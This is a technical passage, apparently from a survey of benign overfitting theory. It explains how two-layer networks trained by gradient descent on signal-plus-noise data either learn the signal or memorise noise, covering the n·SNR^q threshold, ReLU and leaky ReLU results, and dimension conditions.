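Training changes only the vectors w and leaves the factors +1/m and −1/m fixed. Each weight starts as a Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ₀, the initialisation scale, which is small enough to keep f close to zero on every input at first. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights by the step size η times the negative gradient of the logistic loss averaged over all n examples.

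### Splitting a neuron's weights into signal and noise

The gradient of the loss with respect to w is a weighted sum of the patches in the training set. Every step therefore adds some multiple of μ and some multiple of each noise vector ξᵢ to w, and nothing else. After any number of steps, a neuron in group j (where j is +1 or −1) has the weights

w = w₀ + j·γ·μ/‖μ‖² + ρ₁ξ₁/‖ξ₁‖² + … + ρₙξₙ/‖ξₙ‖²,

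where w₀ is the neuron's random starting vector. This is the signal–noise decomposition. Each neuron has one signal coefficient γ and n noise coefficients ρᵢ, all zero at the start.

Dividing by the squared lengths makes the coefficients easy to interpret. The noise vectors are perpendicular to μ, so γ is exactly the change in ⟨w, jμ⟩ since the start of training. Each ρᵢ is approximately the change in ⟨w, ξᵢ⟩. The error comes from small overlaps between different noise vectors and is at most of order n/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

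One step of gradient descent changes the coefficients as follows:

γ ← γ + (η/(nm)) · Σᵢ gᵢ · φ′(⟨w, yᵢμ⟩) · ‖μ‖²

ρᵢ ← ρᵢ + (η/(nm)) · gᵢ · φ′(⟨w, ξᵢ⟩) · ‖ξᵢ‖² · jyᵢ

The factor gᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(yᵢf(xᵢ))) is the steepness of the logistic loss on example i. It is 1/2 when the output is zero and shrinks exponentially once the network fits the example. The slope of the activation, φ′(z) = q·z^(q−1) for positive z and zero otherwise, increases with the neuron's current response to the patch. The squared length appears because the step adds a multiple of the patch to w, and the patch's inner product with itself is its squared length.

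The most important difference between the two rules is that the rule for the signal coefficient γ sums over examples. All examples of a class have the same signal patch, so every example to which the neuron responds contributes to the same γ, while only example i contributes to the noise coefficient ρᵢ. With a thousand examples, γ gets several hundred contributions per step and each ρᵢ gets one.

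The last factor, jyᵢ, is +1 if example i belongs to the neuron's own class and −1 otherwise. Noise coefficients for the neuron's own class can therefore only grow, and those for the other class can only fall. The fall soon ends, because once ⟨w, ξᵢ⟩ is negative, the slope φ′ is zero and example i no longer affects the neuron through its noise patch. The signal coefficient γ never decreases, but in a neuron whose starting weights point the wrong way along μ, it grows only until ⟨w, μ⟩ is close to zero. Only neurons that happen to start with the right sign can therefore acquire a large signal component.

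Earlier analyses followed the inner products ⟨w, μ⟩ and ⟨w, ξᵢ⟩ directly. Cao, Chen and colleagues point out that ⟨w, ξᵢ⟩ can go up and down during training, because changes in other examples' coefficients affect it slightly. Each coefficient moves in only one direction, so it stays large once it becomes large.

### How fast each coefficient grows

Early in training all outputs are close to zero and every gᵢ is close to 1/2. The two update rules then hardly depend on each other. Take a neuron in group +1, and let a be its inner product with μ and b its inner product with the noise vector of one training example from class +1. If both are positive and we leave out constants such as q and 1/2, each step adds

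(η/m) · ‖μ‖² · a^(q−1) to a, and (η/(nm)) · σ_p²d · b^(q−1) to b.

The factor 1/n remains in the second expression because only one example contributes to it. About n/2 examples contribute to the first expression, which cancels the factor 1/n.

The inner product of random Gaussian weights with a fixed vector has a standard deviation of σ₀ times the vector's length. So a starts at about σ₀‖μ‖ and b at about σ₀σ_p√d. The larger a quantity is, the faster it grows, and since q is above 2 its growth is faster than exponential. If we treat the steps as continuous time, a quantity that grows at the rate c·a^(q−1) from the value a₀ follows

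a(t) = a₀/(1 − t/T)^(1/(q−2)), where T = 1/((q − 2)·c·a₀^(q−2)).

This runs off to infinity at the finite time T. In the network the formula stops applying when a reaches order 1, because the outputs are then no longer close to zero, but this happens only shortly before T. Putting in the growth rates and starting values, again without constants, gives

T_signal = m/(η·σ₀^(q−2)·‖μ‖^q)

T_noise = n·m/(η·σ₀^(q−2)·(σ_p√d)^q).

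The ratio of the two times is T_noise/T_signal = n·SNR^q. When it is well above one, the signal coefficient reaches order 1 first, and when it is well below one, the noise coefficients do. The width m, the step size η and the initialisation scale σ₀ all cancel. A smaller σ₀ lengthens both times by the same factor and doesn't change which is shorter.

The product can also be written as n · SNR² · SNR^(q−2), which separates three effects. The factor n appears because all examples share the signal. The factor SNR² compares the squared lengths of the patches, and n · SNR² determined the signal's share in the linear classifier. The factor SNR^(q−2) was absent there. It comes from the random starting weights, which respond more strongly to the longer patch. When SNR is below one, as is usual in this theory, the noise begins with the larger inner product, and a higher q magnifies that advantage.

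Solving for the ratio gives a threshold of SNR = n^(−1/q). *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025), which studies a privacy-preserving form of gradient descent, gives the condition for memorisation in this form, with 1/SNR at least of order n^(1/q). The table shows how the threshold changes with q.

| q | Threshold formula | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 0.032 | 0.001 |
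| 3 | n^(−1/3) | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 4 | n^(−1/4) | 0.18 | 0.032 |
| 5 | n^(−1/5) | 0.25 | 0.063 |

To learn a signal half as strong, the network needs 2^q times as many examples, or eight times as many for q = 3. The derivation above excludes q = 2, where growth is exponential, but the formula still works there. Huang and colleagues prove that, for the q = 2 activation, noise memorisation dominates the early phase of ordinary gradient descent when SNR is below order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

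A linear classifier can do better than the network on the same data. With n = 1,000 and SNR = 0.05, n·SNR² is 2.5, and about 71% of the maximum-margin classifier's output on each training example comes from the signal. For the network with q = 3, n·SNR³ is 0.125, and the noise grows first. The difference comes from the network's activation function and random start.

### Why the slower coefficient hardly moves

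An example with q = 3, n = 1,000 and m = 10 shows how lopsided the outcome is. In units where the noise vectors have length 1, ‖μ‖ equals SNR. Ignoring logarithms, the theorems below allow σ₀σ_p√d to be at most about 1/(m²n) for q = 3, which is 0.00001 here, and b starts at this value.

If SNR is 0.2, a starts at 0.000002, a fifth of b's starting value. But n·SNR³ is 8, so b would take eight times as long as a to reach order 1. The table shows both quantities over time, calculated using the formula for a(t), in units of 0.00001.

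| Time, as a share of T_signal | Signal inner product a | Noise inner product b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 1.07 |
| 90% | 2 | 1.13 |
| 99% | 20 | 1.14 |
| 99.9998% | 100,000 | 1.14 |

The signal is smaller than the noise for the first 82% of the time. It then grows from about 0.00001 to 1 while the noise barely changes. Over the whole period, the signal grows 500,000-fold and the noise grows by 14%. If SNR is 0.05, the quotient is one eighth, and the noise reaches order 1 while the signal grows by 14%. At SNR = 0.1, the quotient is one, and the outcome depends on the constants left out of the derivation.

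In general, if the slower quantity takes R times as long to diverge as the faster one, it has grown by a factor of only (1 − 1/R)^(−1/(q−2)) when the faster one diverges. For q = 3, this factor is 2 when R = 2 and 11 when R = 1.1. Because the factor does not depend on σ₀, even a 10% difference in speed separates the two by any desired margin if the initialisation is small enough.

The outcome is all-or-nothing only when the activation exponent q is above 2. Suppose again that the signal grows eight times as fast as the noise and has to grow 500,000-fold. With q = 2, both grow exponentially, and the noise grows about fivefold in the same time. With ordinary ReLU, the slope of the activation does not depend on the size of the inner product, so both grow linearly, and the noise is about an eighth of the signal's size when the signal reaches 1.

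The continuous-time formula is only a guide, since a proof has to handle discrete steps and a factor gᵢ that is only roughly constant. Allen-Zhu and Li had already proved a lemma for this purpose. It compares two sequences that each grow by a multiple of their own (q − 1)th power, and bounds the slower one by its starting value times a logarithmic factor. They call it a tensor power method bound, after an iterative algorithm in which the largest component of a tensor comes to dominate in the same way. *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (2025) uses similar lemmas, including one that bounds the time to reach a given level when the growth constant is known only to lie between two values.

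Cao, Chen and colleagues use a more elementary argument. In the signal case, they first show that no noise coefficient can exceed σ₀σ_p√d/2 before time n·m/(η·σ₀^(q−2)·(σ_p√d)^q), divided by constants and logarithms. They then show that the largest signal coefficient in each group reaches 2 within half that time if n·SNR^q is large enough. For this second step, they replace the faster-than-exponential growth with exponential growth at the initial rate, which simplifies the proof but multiplies the time by log(1/(σ₀‖μ‖)). The noise case works the same way with signal and noise exchanged.

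### The second stage of training

The first stage ends when some coefficient reaches order 1. The network's outputs are then also of order 1, the factors gᵢ begin to fall at different rates for different examples, and the simple growth rules no longer apply. Training continues until the training loss falls to an arbitrarily small value ε, and the slower coefficients might still catch up during this time.

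The argument against this compares the current weights W with a fixed reference point W*. In the signal case, W* consists of the starting weights plus a large multiple of μ in every neuron, with the sign of the neuron's group. The multiple is large enough to make the loss very small. Since φ is a pure power, scaling all weights by a factor s multiplies the output by s^q. From this property and the convexity of the logistic loss in the output, Cao, Chen and colleagues show that each step reduces the squared distance between W and W* by at least

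(2q − 1)·η·(training loss) − η·ε.

The distance starts at a finite value and cannot fall below zero. So if the second stage runs for order m³/(ηε‖μ‖²) steps, its training losses add up to at most order m³/(η‖μ‖²), up to logarithms. The average loss over those steps is then below ε, so at least one step has a loss below ε.

The same total limits the noise. Each update of a noise coefficient is proportional to gᵢ, and gᵢ is never larger than the loss on example i. A finite total of losses therefore leaves only a finite total push on the noise coefficients. The slope φ′ weakens that push greatly, because the noise inner products are still at their tiny starting scale. Over the whole second stage the noise coefficients grow, relative to their size, by at most about

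m² · SNR⁻² · (σ₀σ_p√d/2)^(q−2).

In the running example, where SNR = 0.2, this quantity is 100 · 25 · 0.000005, or about 1%, before logarithmic factors. The theorem's upper limit on σ₀ keeps it below one in general. Small starting weights are therefore essential here, even though σ₀ cancels from the threshold.

Small values of σ₀ also make training slow. With step size η = 1, the formula for T_signal gives about 125 million steps for the first stage alone in the running example. A larger σ₀ would shorten this stage but could allow the noise to catch up in the second. σ₀ also has a lower limit, because the proof needs a neuron's initial response to each noise vector to be larger than the disturbance from the other examples' noise in order to track the growth of the individual noise coefficients.

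In the noise case, the reference point W* is built from the training noise vectors instead of μ, and by the same reasoning the signal coefficients stay near their starting scale.

### The two theorems

Cao, Chen and colleagues state the outcome in two theorems. Both require d to be at least a power of n and m (for q = 3, order m⁴n⁴ up to logarithms), n and m to exceed a power of log d, and η and σ₀ to lie in suitable ranges. Each theorem has four conclusions, and for any target ε > 0, with probability at least 1 − 1/d, training reaches a step at which all four hold.

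| | Signal learning (Theorem 4.3) | Noise memorisation (Theorem 4.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | n·SNR^q = Ω̃(1) | 1/(n·SNR^q) = Ω̃(1) |
| Large coefficients | The largest γ in each group is Ω(1) | For every training example, the largest ρᵢ among the neurons of its class is Ω(1) |
| Small coefficients | Every ρᵢ is at most Õ(σ₀σ_p√d) in size | Every γ is at most Õ(σ₀‖μ‖) |
| Training loss | At most ε | At most ε |
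| Test loss | At most 6ε + exp(−n²) | Θ(1), and at least 0.1 |

The bound on the test loss in the signal case follows from the small coefficients. A new input has the same signal patch as the training inputs of its class, and its noise patch almost always has an inner product of at most 1/2 with every neuron. The output on the new input then differs by at most 1 from the output on a well-fitted training example, so the loss is higher by at most a constant factor. The term exp(−n²) covers the rare cases where an inner product exceeds 1/2. These are rare because the inner product has a standard deviation of about σ₀σ_p√d, which is 0.00001 in the running example, so 1/2 is tens of thousands of standard deviations from zero.

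Cao, Chen and colleagues call the signal case benign overfitting, but unlike the linear classifiers, this network stores almost no noise. The theorem therefore describes when a network that could memorise its training set learns the feature instead. They acknowledge that it covers only two-layer networks.

### The band between the theorems

The two conditions leave a band of ratios between them where neither theorem applies, because each hides logarithmic factors, including powers of log(1/ε). Cao, Chen and colleagues draw this band as a narrow strip, which is accurate for very large problems because n^(−1/q) eventually changes much faster than any logarithm.

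The band between the two guarantees is wide for problems of ordinary size. The proofs give the hidden factors explicitly, except for one constant in each condition. If we set both constants to one and accept a 1% chance of failure in the random estimates, then with q = 3, n = 1,000 and m = 10 the first theorem requires an SNR above about 15, and the second requires one below about 0.004. These limits differ by a factor of more than 3,000, and the estimated threshold of 0.1 lies between them. Much of this gap probably comes from loose estimates in the proofs, since the growth equations already predict a clear outcome at SNRs of 0.05 and 0.2.

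A simulation supports the narrower range. In *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained this network on two-patch data with q = 3, d = 1,000, m = 10 and σ₀ = 0.001, and recorded the largest signal and noise coefficients over 500 passes through the data. They were studying training with random noise added to the gradients to protect individual records, but also ran ordinary gradient descent for comparison. Ordinary training learned mainly the signal at SNR = 0.6 and mainly the noise at 0.2, so the switch occurred within a factor of three in SNR, in a dimension far below what the theorems require. Two settings are too few to check the exponent q, because that would require finding the switching point at several values of n.

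### Test loss and wrong answers

The second theorem bounds the test loss from below, but this bound would hold even if the network classified every new input correctly. The proof shows that for at least half of all new inputs, neither group's output exceeds 1. On those inputs y·f(x) is at most 1, so the logistic loss is at least log(1 + 1/e), or about 0.31. Averaging over all inputs gives a test loss of at least about 0.16, which the theorem rounds down to 0.1.

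The bound applies at every step of the training period in the theorem, so stopping earlier does not help. The network's outputs on the training examples grow, while those on new inputs stay small.

A rough estimate suggests that the signs are mostly unreliable as well. On a new input, the inner products are about σ₀‖μ‖ for the signal patch and σ₀σ_p√d for the noise patch. The activation raises both to the power q, so the noise term is larger by a factor of about SNR^(−q), which exceeds n in this regime. Averaging over m neurons partly cancels the noise contributions of the two groups, but reduces their difference only by a factor of about √m. Unless m is as large as n², the noise patch should determine the sign of the output on most new inputs, and the test error should be close to one half, though the theorem does not prove this.

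Kou and colleagues show that for ordinary ReLU, where the signal and noise coefficients can both become large, the test error depends on how n‖μ‖⁴ compares with σ_p⁴d rather than on n·SNR^q.

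## ReLU networks that memorise and still generalise

With the activation max(0, z)^q and q above 2, a network that memorises its training examples learns almost nothing of the signal. Kou and colleagues prove that a network with the ordinary ReLU activation, φ(z) = max(0, z), trained on two-patch data, memorises the noise in its training examples and learns some of the signal at the same time, in a nearly fixed ratio. Its accuracy on new inputs depends on whether the signal it learns outweighs the noise it memorises.

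### The theorem

The network and its training are as before except for the activation, and a fraction p of the training labels are wrong. The theorem requires d to exceed a large constant times both n‖μ‖²/σ_p² and n², up to logarithmic factors. The signal length ‖μ‖ must exceed σ_p by a factor of order √(log n), p must be below a small constant, and the step size η and initialisation scale σ₀ must be small enough. The width m may be very large, whereas Cao, Chen and colleagues had to cap it at a power of d.

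For any target ε > 0, gradient descent then reaches a training loss of ε with high probability, after about mn/(ηεσ_p²d) steps up to logarithms. The test error at that point depends on the signal:

- If n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁σ_p⁴d, the test error is at most p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂σ_p⁴d)).
- If n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃σ_p⁴d, the test error is at least p + 0.1.

Here C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants that do not depend on the problem. With ε = 1/(4n), no single training example can have a loss above 1/4. A misclassified example has a loss of at least log 2, about 0.69, so the network fits every label, including the wrong ones. Both bounds still hold during any further training of polynomial length, so in the second case more training does not help.

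The outcome depends on n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d), which equals n·d·SNR⁴, the same quantity that governs the linear classifiers. The thresholds for the two cases differ only by a constant factor, whereas for q > 2 they also differ by powers of logarithms.

### Why no neuron runs ahead

When q is above 2, a neuron that responds slightly more strongly to a patch also learns it faster, so its lead over the other neurons grows. Cao, Chen and colleagues could therefore follow only the strongest neuron in each group. The slope of ReLU is 1 for every positive input, so a neuron whose inner product with a patch is 0.001 receives the same update along that patch as one whose inner product is 1. A small lead at initialisation stays small, so Kou and colleagues have to control all the neurons.

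The constant slope also helps neurons that start out pointing the wrong way along μ. With q > 2, such a neuron gets stuck once its inner product with μ is close to zero. With ReLU the gradient does not shrink there, so the inner product crosses zero and keeps growing on the other side. Every neuron eventually has a signal component of the right sign.

Training is also much faster. The coefficients reach order 1 after about nm/(ησ_p²d) steps, whatever the value of σ₀. In the example with n = 1,000, m = 10, η = 1 and noise vectors of length 1, this takes around 10,000 steps, compared with 125 million for q = 3.

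### A fixed ratio of signal to noise

Let ŷᵢ be the true label of example i and yᵢ its possibly flipped training label. As before, gᵢ is the steepness of the loss on example i. For a neuron in the group of label j, one step of gradient descent changes the signal coefficient by

γ ← γ + (η/(nm)) · ‖μ‖² · [Σ gᵢφ′(⟨w, ŷᵢμ⟩) over correct labels − Σ gᵢφ′(⟨w, ŷᵢμ⟩) over flipped labels],

and the noise coefficient of each example with yᵢ = j by

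ρᵢ ← ρᵢ + (η/(nm)) · ‖ξᵢ‖² · gᵢφ′(⟨w, ξᵢ⟩).

Since φ′ is either 0 or 1, finding the growth rates is a matter of counting. Suppose for the moment that all the gᵢ are equal. The neuron responds to the signal patches of one true class, which has about n/2 examples. Of these, a fraction 1 − p push γ up and a fraction p push it down, so the net push is that of (1 − 2p)n/2 examples. The neuron also responds to the noise patches of about half the examples in its own class, or n/4. Dividing the growth of γ by the growth of the summed noise coefficients gives

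2(1 − 2p) · ‖μ‖²/(σ_p²d) = 2(1 − 2p) · SNR².

The step size, the width, the initialisation and the common value of gᵢ all cancel, so the ratio stays the same throughout training even though gᵢ falls. Kou and colleagues call this the time-invariant coefficient ratio, and prove that for each neuron, γ divided by the sum of the neuron's positive ρᵢ remains of order SNR².

The condition on d ensures that neurons don't stop responding to noise patches during training, which would change the count. Each step increases ⟨w, ξᵢ⟩ by an amount proportional to ‖ξᵢ‖², which is about σ_p²d. The other examples can decrease it through their overlaps with ξᵢ, but each overlap is only of order σ_p²√d, and their sum over n examples is smaller than σ_p²d when d is much larger than n². A neuron that initially responds to the noise of an example from its own class therefore keeps responding to it throughout training.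 With high probability, each neuron has at least n/8 such examples, and at least 40% of the neurons in a group respond to any given example of their class.

By the end of the first stage, ρᵢ is at least 2 in all of these neurons. Each neuron's noise coefficients then sum to order n, and its signal coefficient is of order n·SNR².

### How correct labels outweigh flipped ones

The gᵢ are not exactly equal, and large differences between them could reverse the sign of the signal update. If the network had fitted the correctly labelled examples but not the flipped ones, gᵢ would be close to 0 for the correct examples and close to 1 for the flipped ones. A few flipped examples could then reduce γ faster than many correct ones increase it.

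Kou and colleagues rule this out by bounding the differences between margins, where the margin of an example is yᵢf(xᵢ). They show that no two training margins ever differ by more than 5, so no gᵢ is more than e⁵ (about 148) times another. The margins stay close for two reasons. First, the signal contributes very little to the outputs in this regime, so nearly all of each margin comes from the example's own noise, which the network can use to fit a wrong label as easily as a right one. Second, an example with a larger margin has a smaller gᵢ, so its noise coefficients grow more slowly and the other margins catch up. Chatterji and Long had used the same kind of bound for linear classifiers.

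In the worst case allowed by the bound, each flipped example has as much weight as 148 correct ones. The correct examples then still outweigh the flipped ones if p is below about 0.7%, but the proof requires p to be below half that, about 0.3%, to allow for random variation in the counts. The limit is this low because the worst-case bound is loose. If the gᵢ were equal, any p below one half would be enough.

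### Every network in the theorem memorises

Ignoring its logarithm, the condition d ≥ C·n‖μ‖²/σ_p² is equivalent to n·SNR² ≤ 1/C. The theorem therefore applies only where n·SNR² is small, and there a neuron's signal coefficient is much smaller than its noise coefficient for a single example it has memorised. Every network the theorem covers, on either side of the threshold, fits its training set mainly by memorising noise. The threshold only determines whether this memorising does little harm or ruins the predictions.

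The proof that the training loss converges also reflects this. It shows that the weights approach a reference point with very small loss, formed by adding training noise vectors to the starting weights, with no component added along μ. For networks that learn the signal, Cao, Chen and colleagues built the reference point from μ alone.

Suppose n = 100, d = 1,000,000 and SNR = 0.03, which means ‖μ‖ = 30 if σ_p = 1. If we ignore constants and set every stored noise coefficient to 1, the signal coefficient is n·SNR² = 0.09. On a correctly labelled training example, the example's own noise contributes 1 to the output and the signal contributes 0.09, so about 92% of the output comes from memorised noise.

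On a new input the signal still contributes 0.09. The stored noise contributes about √(n/d) = 0.01, with a random sign, as in the noise-only classifier. The signal's contribution is nine times as large, and the square of that ratio is n·d·SNR⁴ = 81. The table repeats the calculation for two weaker signals. Its last column treats the network's response as linear and leaves out label flips.

| SNR | Signal, on any input | Own noise, on a training input | Stored noise, on a new input | n·d·SNR⁴ | New inputs misclassified |
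|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0025 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 40% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.03 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.01 | 81 | practically none |

A network with q = 3 would do badly on the data in the last row, where n·SNR³ is 0.0027, because its noise coefficients would reach full size while its signal coefficient stayed near its tiny starting value. The ReLU network also memorises, but its signal coefficient grows along with its noise coefficients, and 0.09 is enough for it to generalise.

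### Proving the two bounds

The upper bound on the test error comes from comparing the same two contributions for a whole network. On a new input, the group of neurons for the true class responds to the signal patch with an average output of about γ, while the other group responds only to the noise patch. A neuron's response to fresh noise is typically about σ_p‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is of order √n/(σ_p√d) because stored noise makes up most of the weight vector. The signal is therefore larger than the noise response by a factor of order √(n·d)·SNR². The sum of the wrong group's responses changes smoothly with the Gaussian vector ξ, so large deviations from its mean are exponentially rare. This gives the exponent n·d·SNR⁴, up to a constant.

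Kou and colleagues prove the lower bound by shifting the noise slightly. Let G(ξ) be the total response of group +1 to the noise patch ξ minus that of group −1. If |G(ξ)| exceeds a threshold, set at a certain multiple of the total signal coefficient, the noise decides the sign of the output, and the network misclassifies the input for one of the two possible true labels. The proof constructs a short vector v from the training noise of one class and shows that adding v to ξ and to −ξ changes G by a total of more than four times the threshold. This total combines the values of G at the four points ξ, −ξ, ξ + v and −ξ + v, so |G| must exceed the threshold at one or more of them.

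The length of v is of order σ_p·√(n·d·SNR⁴). Below the threshold this is at most 0.06σ_p, so shifting Gaussian noise by v changes the probability of any event by at most 0.03. All four points therefore have almost the same chance of exceeding the level, and that chance is at least 0.22. In half of these cases the network predicts the wrong label, so its error rate against the true labels is at least 11%. Its test error is then at least p + (1 − 2p) · 0.11, which exceeds p + 0.1 when p is below 1/22.

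### A parallel result for leaky ReLU

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, had proved a similar upper bound for a different network and data model. Their inputs come from the mixture model x = yμ + ξ, and their network applies each neuron to the whole input. The activation is a smoothed leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs where ReLU has slope zero. With noise of unit scale, the test error is at most

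p + 2exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)).

The result holds for any width, even a single neuron. It also holds when an adversary chooses which labels to flip, as long as the average flip rate stays below a small constant. The proof again relies on the losses of all training examples staying within a constant factor of each other, so that the examples with flipped labels cannot dominate.

Their assumption that the dimension d exceeds a constant times both n‖μ‖² and n² log n has almost the same form, so n·SNR² is small here too and these networks also memorise. Frei and colleagues cite a lower bound by Giraud and Verzelen showing that, for Gaussian noise, no method can improve this exponent by more than a constant factor. The loss of accuracy in this regime therefore comes from the difficulty of learning μ from n examples, and a method that did not memorise would face the same limit.

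The convergence argument of Frei and colleagues applies only to activations that always increase, which excludes ReLU because a neuron with a negative input receives no gradient. Following the coefficients neuron by neuron proves convergence for ReLU and reduces the number of training steps needed to reach a loss of ε from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε.

### The simulation and the regime it tests

Kou and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated two-patch data with n = 20 examples, 10% flipped labels and σ_p = 1. They trained ReLU networks with m = 10 for 100 steps, varying d from 100 to 1,100 and ‖μ‖ from 1 to 11. They mapped the test error, estimated from 1,000 new inputs, over this grid and marked where it exceeded 20%. They also plotted training for d = 100 and ‖μ‖ = 5, where the training loss fell towards zero and the test error reached 10%, the lowest possible with this many flipped labels.

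This run does not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires d to exceed a large constant times both n‖μ‖² and n², which are 500 and 400 here, but d is 100. The product n·SNR² is 5, so the network fits the data mostly through the signal. In the linear classifier with the same values, the signal would supply about two thirds of the output on correctly labelled examples. The network still has to store some noise to fit its flipped labels, and does so harmlessly, but it mainly learns the signal, unlike the networks the theorem describes, which mainly memorise.

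Other parts of the grid come closer to meeting the conditions on d. If we set the constants to one and ignore logarithms, these hold when d ≥ 400 and ‖μ‖ ≤ √(d/20), and the threshold is ‖μ‖ = (d/20)^(1/4). For d = 1,100, memorising should therefore be harmless when ‖μ‖ is between about 2.7 and 7.4, which is well inside the range tested.

The flip rate was 10% at every point of the grid, about thirty times the proof's limit of 0.3%. In the plotted run, the largest and smallest margins differed by up to 6, slightly more than the 5 that the proof allows, and the network still learned the signal. This supports the view that the 0.3% limit comes from the method of proof.

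### Storing and expressing

"Memorising" can refer to what a trained network retains or to what affects its predictions. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) defines both using information theory. Storage measures how much someone who already knew the training inputs could learn about their labels by examining the trained model. Every learner that fits all n training labels stores exactly n·H(Y|X) bits, where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about a label given its input.

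In the two-patch model, the input determines the true label, so the only uncertainty comes from label flips. For p = 0.1, this uncertainty is 0.47 bits per example, so a network that fits 100 examples stores 47 bits. This holds for every row of the table above, whether the network misclassifies 40% of new inputs or none. Without flipped labels, storage is zero, even for a classifier built only from noise vectors. Storage measures how many wrong labels a model has fitted, while the coefficients ρᵢ also show when it fits correct labels through noise.

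Suppose we train the same learner many times, each time on a fresh sample, and record its prediction at one fixed new input. The expressed information at that input is the entropy of the recorded predictions. It is zero if they all agree and one bit if two classes come up equally often.

Nikolaou proves that, for two classes, once we know where the learner's most frequent prediction is wrong, expressed information exactly determines the excess error. In the two-patch model every signal coefficient is positive, so the most frequent prediction should be right. The formula then reduces to Kou and colleagues' formula, in which test error equals p plus (1 − 2p) times the probability of missing the true label. In the table, expressed information is about 0.97 bits at SNR = 0.005, 0.63 bits at SNR = 0.01 and practically zero at SNR = 0.03.

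The same contrast appears among different kinds of learner. Nikolaou trained five of them on 4,096 examples with one informative feature, 16 irrelevant ones, and 10% or 20% of labels flipped, depending on the informative feature's value. All five fitted the training labels almost perfectly. One copies the label of the nearest training example, so it often passes on a wrong label. It expressed 0.64 bits, and its error was 12.5 percentage points above the Bayes error. Another uses memorised labels only for inputs it saw in training and otherwise takes a majority vote among training examples with the same value of the informative feature. It expressed 0.007 bits, and its error was 0.1 points above the Bayes error.

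Unlike SNR, expressed information can be estimated on real data, because the estimate requires neither μ nor σ_p. Nikolaou estimates it by training two copies of a learner on separate halves of the data and counting how often they disagree on unlabelled inputs. On 15 real data sets with label noise, choosing the learner with the lowest estimate worked better than choosing by error on held-out labelled examples. The method can fail for models too rigid to represent the true boundary between classes, because they make the same mistakes whichever sample they are trained on and so appear to express very little information.

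## What the conditions on dimension and sample size imply

Most of the theorems in the previous sections require inputs with more than n² coordinates because of how their proofs bound the overlaps between the noise vectors of different examples. Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Leaky ReLU Networks with Moderate Input Dimension*, bound these overlaps differently and need only d proportional to n. Common image data sets do not meet even this weaker condition, and networks trained on them usually overfit in a way that is neither benign nor catastrophic.

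### Interference between stored noise vectors

If a weight vector has stored the noise of every training example, its output on ξᵢ is ρᵢ plus n − 1 cross terms, as in the noise-only classifier. The noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the cross term from example k has size about ρₖ/√d.

The total effect of the cross terms depends on their signs. With n = 1,000, d = 100,000 and coefficients of +1 or −1, the cross terms mostly cancel if the signs are unrelated to the overlaps, and their sum is about √(n/d), or 0.1. If every coefficient has the sign that hurts example i, they add up to about 2.5, which outweighs the example's own term. Training computes the coefficients from these same noise vectors, so the signs cannot be assumed random in a proof. Bounding the cross terms one by one covers the worst case and gives a total of at most n/√d, up to logarithms, which is below one only if d exceeds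 n².

No choice of coefficients can be this bad for all the examples at once. Let N be the matrix whose n rows are the noise vectors, each divided by σ_p√d. Its singular values measure how much it stretches or shrinks vectors, and they would all equal 1 if the rows were perpendicular and of unit length. For Gaussian noise they lie roughly between 1 − √(n/d) and 1 + √(n/d), which is between 0.9 and 1.1 in the example. The root-mean-square interference over the 1,000 examples is then at most about 0.21, whatever the signs. This bound depends only on n/d, so it remains useful when d is a fixed multiple of n.

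The proofs of Cao, Chen and colleagues and of Kou and colleagues follow the coefficient of each example through training, so they need the bound for individual examples. Karhadkar and colleagues argue about the total length of the weights, which lets them use the average instead.

### The conditions compared

The table gives the conditions on d, up to constants and logarithms. Its last column uses n = 1,000 and, where the condition depends on the width, m = 10. The XOR result is by Xu and colleagues, as Karhadkar and colleagues report it. It applies to data whose classes no straight boundary can separate.

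| Result | Setting | d must exceed | d for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao, Chen and colleagues | Two-patch data, activation max(0, z)³ | m⁴n⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Xu and colleagues | XOR data, two-layer network | n⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Kou and colleagues | Two-patch data, ReLU | n², and n‖μ‖²/σ_p² | 10⁶ |
| Frei and colleagues | Mixture data, smoothed leaky ReLU | n², and n‖μ‖²/σ_p² | 10⁶ |
| Cao, Gu and Belkin | Mixture data, linear classifier | n², and n‖μ‖/σ_p | 10⁶ |
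| Karhadkar and colleagues | Mixture data, leaky ReLU | n | 10³ |

The first entry is so large because the proof limits the initialisation scale σ₀ from both sides. For q = 3, a neuron's starting response to a noise vector, σ₀σ_p√d, has to lie between the interference n/√d and about 1/(m²n). This requires √d > m²n², or d > m⁴n⁴. For q = 4 the same calculation gives m²n⁴, and the theorem keeps that condition for larger q. As q approaches 2 the exponents grow without limit, and at q = 2.5 the condition is already m⁸n⁶. Kou and colleagues set no lower limit on σ₀, and their condition stays at n².

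### Leaky ReLU networks with d proportional to n

Karhadkar and colleagues scale the inputs to a length of about one and write each as

x = √γ·yv + √(1 − γ)·ξ,

where v is a unit vector and the noise ξ is perpendicular to v, with variance 1/d in each coordinate. The number γ is the signal's share of the squared length of the input, so SNR² = γ/(1 − γ), which is almost the same as γ when the signal is weak. Exactly k of the n training labels are wrong. Test error counts mistakes against the true labels.

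The network has 2m neurons, half adding to the output and half subtracting from it. Training changes only the first-layer weights. The activation is a leaky ReLU whose slope for negative inputs is α, between 0 and 1. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), is exactly zero once an example's margin reaches 1. Gradient descent can therefore stop after finitely many steps, and Karhadkar and colleagues prove that it always does when some linear rule fits the training labels.

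They also prove that, after training, the square root of the sum of the network's squared weights is at most a constant times ‖w*‖/(α√m), where w* is the maximum-margin linear classifier. They call this approximate margin maximisation. The rest of the argument uses only this property and the fact that the network fits its training set, so it applies to any training method that produces both.

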